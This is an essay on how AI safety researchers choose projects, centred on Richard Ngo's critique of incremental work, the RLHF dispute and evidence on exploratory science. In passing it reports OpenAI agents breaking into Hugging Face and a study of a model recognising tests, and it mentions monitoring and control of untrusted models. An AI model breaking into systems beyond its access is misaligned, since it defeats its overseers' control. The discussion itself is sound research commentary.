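In the rest of his comment, Ngo complained that large parts of AI safety were "not even aspiring to be the type of thing that could solve misalignment". His examples included capability evaluations, demonstrations meant to alarm people, forecasting, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and California's SB 1047, the failed bill that came before SB 53. He thought most of the field was really trying to write a persuasive memo for politicians.

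When questioned, Ngo divided safety work into three kinds. Some is useful mainly through politics. Some is engineering, which uses whatever works to make models better aligned. The third kind is science, and he wants more of it. He thinks one sign of scientific work is that it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Another is that if it succeeds, people will know beforehand that the problem is solved. He regards agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good.

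Ngo therefore has his own criteria. He asks that research bear on a deep question, which is close to the second link in the route, but objects to requiring the third and fourth links, a user and a date. This makes his position stricter than a general defence of curiosity and easier to defend.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that many people in AI safety believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk. In his view, the vast majority of progress in the world happens that way. Monitoring a model's written reasoning or controlling an untrusted model could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be certain of that in advance. Another participant didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but still expected large reductions in risk. Shah also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science.

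Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, was surprised to find his scenarios on Ngo's list. He described his work as forecasting combined with ambitious plans to solve nearly all the problems. Ngo said he had a higher standard for political ambition, which meant changing the system itself rather than getting it to do something. He also withdrew the word "marginalist", his term for the work he was criticising, and admitted that his line about everyone having "given up" needed more nuance.

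Shah's strongest argument concerns how far small improvements can help. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped curve as safety work improves:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s stands for how well people have prepared. Increasing s by a small amount d raises p by about d × p × (1 − p). An increase of 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points if p is 50%, but only 0.2 points if p is 2%. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed can therefore reasonably dismiss incremental work and put all their effort into seeking a breakthrough. But Ngo puts the chance of doom below 50%, in the middle of the curve, where Shah would expect ordinary engineering to do the most good.

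Shah could think of a few ways to hold both views, such as believing that people can hardly ever tell which measures are improvements. Ngo's position seems closest to this one. He says he is confused about whether human feedback training, evaluations and most governance work are good, bad or neutral, even on average. Shah accepts that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but thinks the total effect of engineering is clearly positive.

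So the two disagree mostly about whether incremental safety work does more good than harm, and the history of breakthroughs can't settle that. If such work usually helps, breakthroughs like Newton's and Darwin's are no reason to stop doing it.

### Curiosity's record in AI

Another participant agreed that curiosity drives important science but asked whether it had also created the danger. They suggested that curiosity was the main reason AI advanced until commercial motives took over in recent years. They hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because someone absorbed in an interesting problem may not notice when solving it does harm.

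Ngo answered that early AI researchers really were trying to understand thought, and that the field gave up this aim when it turned to deep learning and began to pursue easily measured scores. He conceded that anyone can explain the past to suit their theory, but he derived from his account the claim that researchers held back from deep learning partly because it offered little insight into how thinking works. A historian could check this claim, though Ngo hadn't looked it up.

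Some published examples support the worry more than the answer. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing discoveries that led to practical improvements. Finding *induction heads*, parts of a language model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it, led to better designs for another type of network. Finding register tokens, extra inputs with no content, improved models that process images. As Ngo would predict, these findings had uses that their discoverers may not have foreseen. But most of the uses the paper lists made AI systems better at their tasks, so they are better evidence that exploratory work gets used than that it reduces risk.

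Google DeepMind replies that the field already explores too much, because researchers enjoy it. The team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected work and that strict time limits may mean missing some of them. But it says the hard part is identifying the great ideas, not persevering with them.

Ngo had partly granted the point about oversupply in 2023, when he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, later moved the other way. He wrote that he should have been more charitable about the indirect benefits of understanding models, and had become more sympathetic to exploratory work such as *gradient routing*, which confines what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parts of it. He thought such work might make things possible in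 future that nobody knows about now.

### What the studies counted

Ngo chose Newton and Darwin because they suit his argument. Several groups have tried to do better by starting from useful inventions and tracing the research behind them, but their answers differ enormously.

In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense ran *Project Hindsight*, in which teams of scientists and engineers traced 20 weapons systems back to the research and early development that had made them possible. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Science* in 1967 that they had analysed about 700 of these contributions. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two contributions, came from basic research with no practical aim.

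The study mostly looked back about 20 years, so it left out the physics that all the weapons depended on. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this, and thought undirected science had been very important over 50 years or more. The sponsor also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to know whether its own research spending was worthwhile.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, then commissioned a study called TRACES (1968). TRACES followed the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, back about 50 years and found that around 70% of the key events came from research with no particular mission. Using a longer period and different inventions had nearly reversed the earlier result, and each study's result suited its funder.

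Comroe and Dripps did the best-known medical study, *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked doctors to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease over the previous 30 years. With consultants, they then picked out 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. In 41% of the articles, the researchers had shown no interest in a medical problem at the time. By a separate classification, about 62% described basic research.

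Comroe and Dripps selected and classified the articles largely by judgement, and they favoured more support for basic science. Grant, Green and Mason re-examined the study in *Basic Research and Health* (2003) and concluded that nobody could reliably repeat it. When they used citations to trace the research behind advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, only 2% to 21% of it was basic. Their result shows how much the answer depends on the method, but it doesn't give the right figure for heart and lung medicine, because newborn care may depend less on basic science than heart surgery does and because they defined "basic" differently.

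### Counting the failures

All of these studies start from successes and look back. They can estimate what share of successes came from exploratory work, but a researcher choosing a project needs to know how often exploratory work succeeds. Suppose that scientists carry out 10,000 exploratory projects and 1,000 targeted at a particular use, and that ten become breakthroughs, eight of them exploratory. Exploration then produced 80% of the breakthroughs, but only 0.08% of the exploratory projects succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the targeted projects.

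The problem is made worse because people tend to forget failures. Galileo is famous, but hardly anyone can name the other people in 1609 who were curious about things that turned out to be uninteresting. Failed plans are forgotten too, so the remedy is to start with a list of projects and follow all of them, including those that led nowhere.

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat looked for patents connected with more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made over 27 years. Fewer than 10% of the grants produced a patent directly, but about 30% produced articles that a later patent cited. Most of the practical effect they could measure therefore came through other people's inventions, which the original researchers may never have heard about. They also found no systematic difference between basic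 and applied grants in whether a patent later cited their results.

This result is awkward both for the view that declaring a practical aim makes research much more likely to be used and for the view that undirected curiosity works better, since each predicts that one kind of grant would outperform the other. However, a patent may cite an article that the inventor didn't need, and many useful results never appear in a patent. Counting patents also gives a minor device the same weight as a cure for a common cancer, which matters because Ngo's argument is about rare, enormous successes. And even the basic grants came from an agency with a medical purpose, whose reviewers had considered why the work was important. The study therefore compares more and less specific routes within medicine, and provides little evidence about research with no purpose at all.

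| Study | Started from | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons systems | 0.3% of events were undirected science | Looked back only about 20 years |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | About 70% of events had no mission | Very few cases |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | 41% of key articles had no medical aim | Relied on the authors' judgement |
| Grant, Green and Mason | Care of newborn babies | 2–21% of the research was basic | One specialty |
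| Li, Azoulay and Sampat | Over 365,000 grants | Basic and applied grants about equally likely to be cited | Patents don't measure benefit |

None of these studies tests Ngo's second claim, that asking for a route puts people off important work. The closest evidence comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso. Their *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute gives scientists great freedom, looks for long-term success and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and required applicants to define what they would deliver. The Hughes-funded scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in newer directions.

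This supports Ngo better than the story of Newton does. But the scientists weren't randomly assigned to their funders, so the institute may have spotted promise that the comparison didn't account for. It also offered generous funding as well as freedom. The scientists had already shown they were outstanding, so a student shouldn't expect the same benefit. And the measure of success was citations, which the lie-detector paper had plenty of.

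### Waiting for the use

In the TRACES study, research with no mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation it contributed to, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. If exploratory AI research took as long, very little of what starts now would help anyone within a decade. Critics of Project Hindsight reasonably said its 20-year window was too short to judge the value of basic science. But for someone who expects dangerous AI within 20 years, work that takes longer than that to become useful would come too late to help, so Hindsight's window is closer to the right one.

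Delays in AI can be much shorter. Researchers at Anthropic published an influential paper on breaking activations into features in October 2023, and about two years later their colleagues used features in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both groups worked for the same company, and the software already existed. An outside theorist whose result can't be used until someone invents a new training method could wait far longer.

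Gurnee and colleagues published a more recent exploratory result, the "global workspace" paper, in July 2026. In theories of the human mind, a global workspace is a shared store of information that many specialised processes can use. Three months is too soon, even in AI, to judge the result by whether anyone has used it. Better early signs would be another group reproducing the finding on a different company's model, or an auditor describing a decision that changed because of it. If neither has happened by the summer of 2028, people should begin to doubt that the result will be useful for safety, since it will have had the same two years that features took.

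### One researcher or a whole field

The case for exploratory research is much stronger as a reason for a field to have some explorers than as advice to a particular person. If an exploratory project has a 2% chance of a major discovery, one researcher will probably find nothing. But if 50 people try independent ideas with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

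How many there should be depends on diminishing returns. Suppose that value rises with the square root of the number of people, so that 100 researchers achieve only ten times as much as one. If a share x of the field explores and the rest do focused work,

total value = r√x + √(1 − x)

where r is how much exploration is worth compared with focused work when the same number of people do each. The total is highest when

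x = r² / (1 + r²)

If exploration is as valuable as research with a stated route, half the field should explore. If it is half as valuable, the best share is 20%. The share never reaches zero, but that follows from the assumption that the first few people in any area are extremely productive.

The time left before dangerous AI changes r. Suppose that exploration would be worth 1.2 times as much as focused work if there were unlimited time, and that focused work pays off soon enough in any case. An exploratory discovery has a 25% chance of becoming useful within five years and a 60% chance within 15:

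| Time left | r | Best share of explorers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.30 | 8% |
| 15 years | 0.72 | 34% |
| 5 or 15 years, equally likely | 0.51 | 21% |

These inputs are invented, but they show why two sensible people can disagree so much. Google DeepMind's team thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years to favour work that would be useful in that time. It says its urgency won't make sense to someone confident that AGI is far away. But it also says feedback would speed up research even if AGI were 20 years off, so a longer timeline would weaken only part of its argument.

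More efficient exploration would raise the best share. If each explorer could try twice as many ideas with the same resources, r² would double, and the best share of 21% in the table would rise to 34%. AI agents might make exploration more efficient by running more experiments for each person.

Whether the next researcher should explore depends on how many people already do, as well as on the best share. If the best share is 21% and half the field already explores, the next person should do focused work, even though exploration remains valuable. If only 5% explore, the next person should explore, even though focused work should remain the larger group. The DeepMind team and Ngo could agree on the best share and still give opposite advice because they disagree about the present one. Nobody has counted how many people are exploring now.

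A researcher's record also matters. Suppose a newcomer has a 20% chance of being gifted at exploration, and that gifted researchers find something real in 40% of attempts while others do so in 10%. The chance that the newcomer is gifted falls to 7% after three attempts with no finding, and rises to 73% after two findings in three attempts. This supports Google DeepMind's advice to consider switching to focused work after several unsuccessful rounds, and to return to exploration later with better skills. But about 22% of gifted explorers would also fail three times in a row, so a strict rule to switch after three failures would lose some of the people the field most needs.

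The team accepts that people often work much better on something that fascinates them. A researcher who gets twice as much done on a puzzle they love may be right to choose it over a slightly more useful project that bores them. They should check that they do get more done, since a fascinating project can also take up time without producing anything.

### When to go ahead without a route

One participant in the discussion proposed that researchers may work without a proxy task if they can explain why one is hard to find for their subject and why further investigation is worthwhile anyway. Google DeepMind's side called this reasonable but a high bar. The rule is useful because it replaces a prediction about the distant future with two claims about the present that other people can examine. For example, a colleague could dispute the claim that nobody can build a test for whether a model has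 a goal because nobody can yet say what having one would mean, but could not dispute the claim that the research might turn out to be important.

The evidence suggests some further conditions:

1. The researcher can name a major question that the work might help to answer, as Galileo could, even if they can't name a user.
2. Few people have searched the subject before, perhaps because the model is new or the measurement has only just become possible.
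3. Failure is affordable. A month of one person's time needs much less justification than three years of a large team's.
4. The researcher has made discoveries this way before, or works closely with someone who has.
5. Enough time probably remains for somebody to find a use and act on it.
6. The work has no obvious use that would do serious harm.

A project doesn't need to score well on all six. Exploring a brand-new model can be sensible for a beginner if it is cheap, or for someone with an exceptional record even if it is expensive. A beginner who proposes three years of expensive work on a crowded subject, with no question in mind, is likely to be refused.

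People who don't meet the conditions can often start with a provisional aim and change it as they learn. The DeepMind team did this when it read many transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training. Its first tentative goals were to discover strange behaviour and to find out whether the training caused the model to recognise tests. The researchers found some recognition of tests and odd signs of apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". They report that the work was much less productive before they had a goal. This is one team's impression of one project, but the method is easy to copy, and Google DeepMind often recommends it over pure curiosity for people early in their careers.

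Funders can apply the same conditions without asking applicants to invent a route. An application for exploratory work could state the question, explain why nobody can yet name a use, describe what the applicant's earlier explorations found, and give a date for review. At the review, the researcher would have to show something they had learned that somebody else could check. The funder should also keep a list of every exploratory grant, including those that produced nothing. After ten years it would have a record of how often exploration failed, which the historians of weapons and heart surgery lacked.

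## Routes that lead to harm, and reasoning that deceives the reasoner

A project can follow its planned route exactly and still leave the world worse off. The formula for a project's value subtracts expected harm, but the person estimating that harm usually wants the project to go ahead. Safety researchers still argue about one such case, a technique some of them developed to make AI systems do what people want, which worked and helped create ChatGPT.

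### The dispute over human feedback

A language model fresh from its main training predicts how a text will continue. Given a question, it may produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns such a model into an assistant. In OpenAI's version, people first write good answers for the model to imitate, which is ordinary supervised learning. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

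chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Finally, the language model generates many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the earlier model discourages strange text that happens to score well.

The safety argument for the method was that people can recognise good behaviour they can't define. Nobody has a formula for a helpful and honest answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. The researchers also saw the method as a first step towards supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Geoffrey Irving wanted AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, and Paul Christiano wanted to build more capable systems by combining many systems that imitate people.

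Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes what followed in *What just happened?* (2026) as a history of well-intentioned work having the opposite of its intended effect. The method was first used to train simple behaviour in toy environments and then applied to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to build larger models, partly because only a strong model could hold a useful conversation about human values. Christiano told Ngo that he didn't support the push, although one book on the period counts him among those who did.

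ChatGPT used techniques from InstructGPT and, as Ngo understands it, much of the code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. The safety argument for WebGPT was that a model able to look things up would be more honest. A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good theory of impact. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

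Few safety results have been adopted more widely, so the dispute is about whether their adoption did good. One of the two defences Christiano offers in the passages Ngo quotes is that ChatGPT's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. If he is right, human feedback changed little.

Ngo's main evidence against this is a result that OpenAI announced with InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This counts against Christiano's claim only if the GPT-3 model had already been trained to imitate good answers. Otherwise imitation, which was also part of InstructGPT's training, might account for most of the gain. In the sentence reporting the result, OpenAI calls the larger model only GPT-3. Ngo adds in brackets that it had been trained by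 imitation, citing a figure in the paper.

Even then, the result measures only what particular raters preferred. InstructGPT had been trained on labellers' preferences, so Beth Barnes, METR's founder, thought it had probably overfitted to them. Ngo first replied that this made little difference to his point, but conceded in the comments that it could bring the figure of 100 "a long way down". A preference for the small model's answers also doesn't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better than the large one. The comparison can't show how soon another company would have released a popular chatbot.

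Ngo also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said of the company's early chatbot Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot", referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which Ngo says had no such training, gave some unhinged replies, though it also differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Human feedback probably helped turn language models into popular products, but it is still unclear whether imitation alone would have done the same a few months later.

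### Would a later start have been worse?

Christiano's other defence would hold even if the method did speed up AI. He argues that avoiding the method would have created an *overhang*, a gap between what AI could do and what people realised it could do. On his account, progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed the gap.

A toy example shows when this works. Let the computing power devoted to AI start at 1 unit, and let the dangerous period run from 100 units to 1,000:

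| Growth in computing power | Dangerous period begins | Ends | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly from the start | Year 6.6 | Year 10 | 3.3 years |
| Starts five years late, then quadruples yearly | Year 8.3 | Year 10 | 1.7 years |
| Starts five years late, then doubles yearly | Year 11.6 | Year 15 | 3.3 years |
| Quadruples yearly from the start | Year 3.3 | Year 5 | 1.7 years |

If a late start leads to a rush, starting early doubles the time available to study nearly dangerous systems, but otherwise it only loses five years. The last row is the worst because an early success excites investors so much that the rush begins at once.

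Events after ChatGPT look uncomfortably like the last row. Ngo reports that investment in AI made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also points out that people used overhangs to defend speeding up whichever ingredient they worked on, and assumed that some other ingredient would limit progress. Because they were speeding up different ingredients, little was left to limit it. One commenter defends a narrower version of the overhang argument, that if AI starts to improve its own software, it will improve more slowly if the world has fewer chips. Another answers that this stage now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware, so using up the overhang early was about as badly timed as it could be.

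Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote the most detailed reply from someone Ngo criticises. Marks finds the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect", but he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself. He defends trying the simple method first because otherwise, if debate had seemed to work, nobody could have told whether the debating helped or only the human labels.

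Marks accepts that he should stop making similar choices if those ones made things worse, but he isn't persuaded that they did. Present AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. Many of them reason in text that people can read, and they help somewhat with tasks that nobody can score automatically. Marks thinks this could easily have turned out worse, and that past safety work deserves some of the credit. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of it to luck.

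Nobody has a measurement that would settle this. The harm was also harder to predict than it looks now. A commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, had praised a follow-up paper, which trained models to summarise text, for measuring how the method broke down under too much optimisation. Ngo called this surprising and said it made him somewhat more inclined to think the work had been a reasonable bet. The researchers could still have asked early on who else would want a method that makes AI do as people ask, and a product team was an obvious answer.

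### A rule against speeding up capabilities

Some machine learning researchers have proposed a rule that would have raised that question. Under this rule, safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities, and researchers should show this by measuring both.

Take image classifiers that have to notice when a picture is unlike anything in their training data. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, so a team can report progress on safety after simply building a better classifier. The rule gives credit only for the rest:

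credit = gain in safety − (usual safety gain per point of capability × gain in capability)

If each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection, a method that raises accuracy by four points and detection by three gets credit for one point of detection, because the accuracy gain would usually bring the other two. Following the usual trend to perfect accuracy would raise detection only to about 88% on a common measure, where guessing scores 50%, so somebody has to work on detection itself. Ren and colleagues asked a similar question about benchmarks by comparing many models, whereas this rule tests a single method.

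Researchers can also split a goal into parts and apply the rule to each. Truthfulness combines having correct beliefs, being suitably confident in them and reporting them honestly. Correct beliefs make a system better at nearly everything, including AI research, so the rule favours work on the other two.

Training models on human feedback would probably have broken the rule, because its proposers count helpfulness and following clear instructions as capabilities, and they note that people tend to prefer smarter models' answers. But a team that tested only mathematics and general knowledge might have approved the method, because its largest effect was on whether ordinary people wanted to use the resulting models. The proposers accept that making AI safer also makes it easier to sell, but they consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. ChatGPT's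 success is a good reason to doubt that the effect is so small, at least for methods that customers notice.

Marks objects to the distinction itself. He thinks a scientist who studies either alignment or capabilities will keep running into questions about the other, and that avoiding those questions leads to bad science. He adds that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so any real progress on alignment will make the products more valuable. The proposers concede that safety work might one day require an advance in capabilities, but they see no need to spend years on general capabilities before starting on a safety problem. Their position would have ruled out scaling up language models in order to have something to align.

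Another commenter on Ngo's post suggested asking who would fix the fault if the researcher didn't. Companies eventually repair faults that embarrass them or lose them customers. Repairing one early doesn't give anyone more time to deal with it, and it removes an obstacle to the next model, so the researcher would do more good working on faults that nobody has to fix before a release. The reply was that a company will fix a fault long before governments would halt AI development over it, so the world can't count on having enough time once a fault becomes obvious.

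### When only careful developers listen

Safety research might also do harm without improving anyone's AI. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* is a forum post whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
2. Cautious developers improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
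3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

Each new safeguard slows the cautious developers, so the reckless ones pull ahead. Their lead then grows because capable AI attracts investment and helps to build its successor. Successful safety research would therefore make it more likely that a reckless developer leads.

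The conclusion needs one more step, because the same research also makes the cautious developers' AI safer. With invented numbers:

| | Chance that a cautious developer leads | Risk if it does | Risk if a reckless one leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new research | 60% | 10% | 30% | 18.0% |
| Safeguards slow cautious developers a lot | 45% | 5% | 30% | 18.8% |
| Safeguards slow them slightly | 55% | 5% | 30% | 16.3% |
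| They slow them a lot, but reckless developers adopt a few | 45% | 5% | 27% | 17.1% |

The research does net harm only in the second row. With these risks, and if reckless developers adopt none of it, the research would do net harm only if the chance that a cautious developer leads were below 48%.

The post suggests that the second premise is the weakest, which seems right. Safety checks do use computing power, failed checks cause delays, and a company with principles may turn down profitable contracts. But the post also notes that the top developers have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. Recklessness can also slow a company down, as when OpenAI had to extend its monitoring to far more of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Customers may also prefer a supplier that doesn't leak their data. The post responds that a dangerous AI system might hide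 its faults until it was too late, and that business customers' preferences have little to do with catastrophe.

Holden Karnofsky, a former funder of AI safety research who now works at Anthropic, gives the best answer in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. He says the part of working at a developer he likes most is taking an idea that might reduce risk, finding the many ways it fails in practice, and fixing them until it is cheap. Other companies can then copy it without losing the race. The second premise doesn't apply to a safeguard that costs almost nothing, and the fourth doesn't apply if every company copies it. He compares this to campaigns for cage-free eggs, which succeed because the change is cheap for the companies and still helps the animals.

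His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the most reckless developer might decide the outcome whatever the others do. Karnofsky answered that the side with most of the resources usually wins. His example was the police, who accept restraints that criminals ignore, yet the rule of law mostly survives. He expects the AI systems of the more responsible companies to help contain the others. But he assumes that the less responsible companies are behind, and says "if they're not, then we do have a problem". The four premises imply that they won't be behind, so his optimism about the race depends on safety continuing to take little time and money.

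Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause suggests that a cautious company that fears falling behind can instead give up a burdensome safeguard. This keeps the company in the race but wastes the research behind the safeguard. The argument is a good reason to work on making safeguards less burdensome, or on evidence that a regulator could use to require them of everyone. It counts most against research that only adds another burdensome precaution for the companies that already take the most.

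### A route for every project

Ngo is less interested in whether human feedback did net harm than in how people reasoned about it. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably do the reasoning needed to judge this. He complains that nobody else can either, but that people did it anyway and kept reaching conclusions that suited them.

Ngo starts from the fact that the future could go in many ways. A researcher who wants to justify a project can look for a future in which it helps. Suppose a useless project looks valuable in one out of five imaginable futures, and a good project in one out of two. If the researcher considers ten unrelated futures, the chance of finding at least one that favours the project is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, for the useless project and 99.9% for the good one. Finding such a future therefore raises the odds that the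 project is good by only 12%. If the researcher had picked one future in advance and found that the project helped in it, the odds would have risen by a factor of 2.5.

In Ngo's account, career incentives then determine the future that people settle on. He says that his own reasons for joining OpenAI were in large part money, prestige and closeness to power, and that he once voted down a post criticising the field's silence about AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. Others argued that language models were a safer path to advanced AI than reinforcement learning, then helped to pioneer reinforcement learning on language models, which he takes as strong evidence that the argument was insincere. He calls the general tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*.

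The most common excuse was that somebody else would do it anyway. Ngo points out that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had researchers motivated by safety working on chatbots around the same time. If each of three teams says the others would do the same work within six months, each can claim to have sped things up by only six months, even though together they may have sped things up by years. The counterfactual link in a route has the same flaw whenever the people who "would do it anyway" are making the same calculation. One commenter described a related trick as "accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good effects of their work and assume the bad ones would have happened regardless.

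Researchers who resist these incentives can be penalized for it. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ways to get more out of language models, including giving them space to think before answering. It published none of them because they would have advanced capabilities. He says the group got almost no credit for this, and for some time it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Marks adds that people can see the effects of what they did more easily than of what they chose not to do, so reviews of past work favour those who did the most.

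However, Ngo's theory is nearly as flexible as the reasoning he attacks. When a commenter pointed out that Christiano and a colleague had left OpenAI for a small theory organisation, which isn't what people chasing prestige would do, Ngo replied that the benefits of staying at a large company diminish after a few years. If both staying and leaving fit the theory, neither is much evidence for it. Another commenter observed that Ngo's attacks on the field have won him status too. Others think honest disagreement explains most of what happened. For instance, someone who expects AI systems to do most alignment research has a sincere reason to be less afraid of capable systems.

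Ngo wants the field to presume that people who appeal to hard-to-check counterfactuals are rationalising, unless they have shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising their own employer. A critic replied that this would rule out too many good plans, and that he preferred a community where people reason about consequences as honestly as they can, even if they sometimes deceive themselves. The critic is right that choosing a project requires counterfactuals, since refusing to estimate what would happen otherwise amounts to assuming an answer. But Ngo's case doesn't depend on researchers being insincere. If even sincere researchers can build a convincing route to impact for nearly any project, such a route is weak evidence that the project is valuable.

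### When even the sign is uncertain

Later in the same interview, Karnofsky said that he has "to live with the possibility" that his overall effect will be negative. For impact on the scale that attracts people to AI, he put the odds of doing good rather than harm at "worse than 51/49", and said that the more one learns, the closer they come to "50+ε%", or barely better than even. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause, but he suggests fields such as farm animal welfare or global poverty for someone who wants a smaller but more reliable benefit.

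If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, the expected value of a project is

(2p − 1) × size

where p is the chance that it does good. At 51%, this is 2% of the size. A project with 60% odds is worth 20% of its size, so the uncertain project has to be ten times as large to match it. AI projects may well be that much larger. The trouble is that an error of two percentage points in p would make the expected value negative, and nobody can estimate p that precisely.

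It is also uncertain whether doing nothing helps or harms. Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and held it back, according to Amodei, for fear of speeding up the AI race. Ngo praises the decision, while one commenter wishes that Anthropic, rather than OpenAI, had won the first users.

Someone this uncertain should investigate further before committing. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Going ahead immediately has an expected value of 2 units. If a month's investigation gives the right answer 60% of the time, barely better than chance, then going ahead only after a favourable answer has an expected value of 0.51 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.49 × 0.4 × 100, or 11 units. Weak evidence is most valuable when the odds are nearly even, but only to someone who would stop after an unfavourable answer.

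It also makes sense to choose projects where somebody could notice and reverse any harm. A team can withdraw a test that turns out to mislead auditors, which it could not do with a published training method that makes every model more capable.

### Checks on one's own reasoning

The simplest check is to write the route down, including how the project could do harm, before seeing any results. This keeps researchers from searching through possible futures afterwards for one that fits the project. The best evidence for a similar practice comes from medicine. Since researchers began registering large trials of heart treatments and naming the main outcome in advance, fewer of those trials have reported a benefit, which suggests that some earlier successes came from choosing the outcome afterwards. This evidence is about reporting results, so it makes the practice promising for choosing projects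 but doesn't prove that it works there.

Researchers should also name the observation that would end the project. The lie-detector team might have agreed to stop if asking the model a follow-up question caught nearly as many lies. A team worried about causing harm could agree to stop if product engineers took up its method before any safety team did. Ngo recommends that people publicly state the beliefs on which a decision depends, then admit when events disprove them or announce that their reasons have changed. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement. If Amodei had publicly said that Anthropic intended not to advance capabilities, its staff could have held him to that when the company began advancing them.

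The evidence for stopping conditions comes from a few cases and is mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, but Anthropic rewrote its condition for pausing. A condition seems to hold better when researchers have little to lose by stopping, so they should set it early, before jobs and reputations depend on the project.

A sceptic with nothing to gain from the project should read both the route and the stopping condition. Redwood's review of OpenAI's accidental grading shows that outside criticism can be useful without being hostile. That is only one example, and reviewers with nothing to gain are hard to find in a field where a few funders and employers support so many people. Marks, who works at an AI developer, advises people considering such a job to discuss it with thoughtful people who don't have one.

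Finally, some limits should hold whatever the estimate is, because the estimate itself is in doubt. A researcher might refuse to publish a method that makes models more capable in general, or to work on a project they would have to mislead colleagues about. Ngo suggests choosing as though many others will choose the same way, which would have shown that "somebody else would do it anyway" was an excuse. Marks asks himself whether he would be glad for every developer to have his results. If so, he probably isn't just helping his own company to win. He admits he publishes less than he used to, which he calls "maybe a bad sign".

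A fixed limit will sometimes block a project that would have done good. Limits can also fail in practice, as they did when OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally trained on their models' reasoning. A limit is therefore more reliable when something other than the researcher's own judgement detects a breach, such as an automatic check or a colleague with the authority to stop the work.
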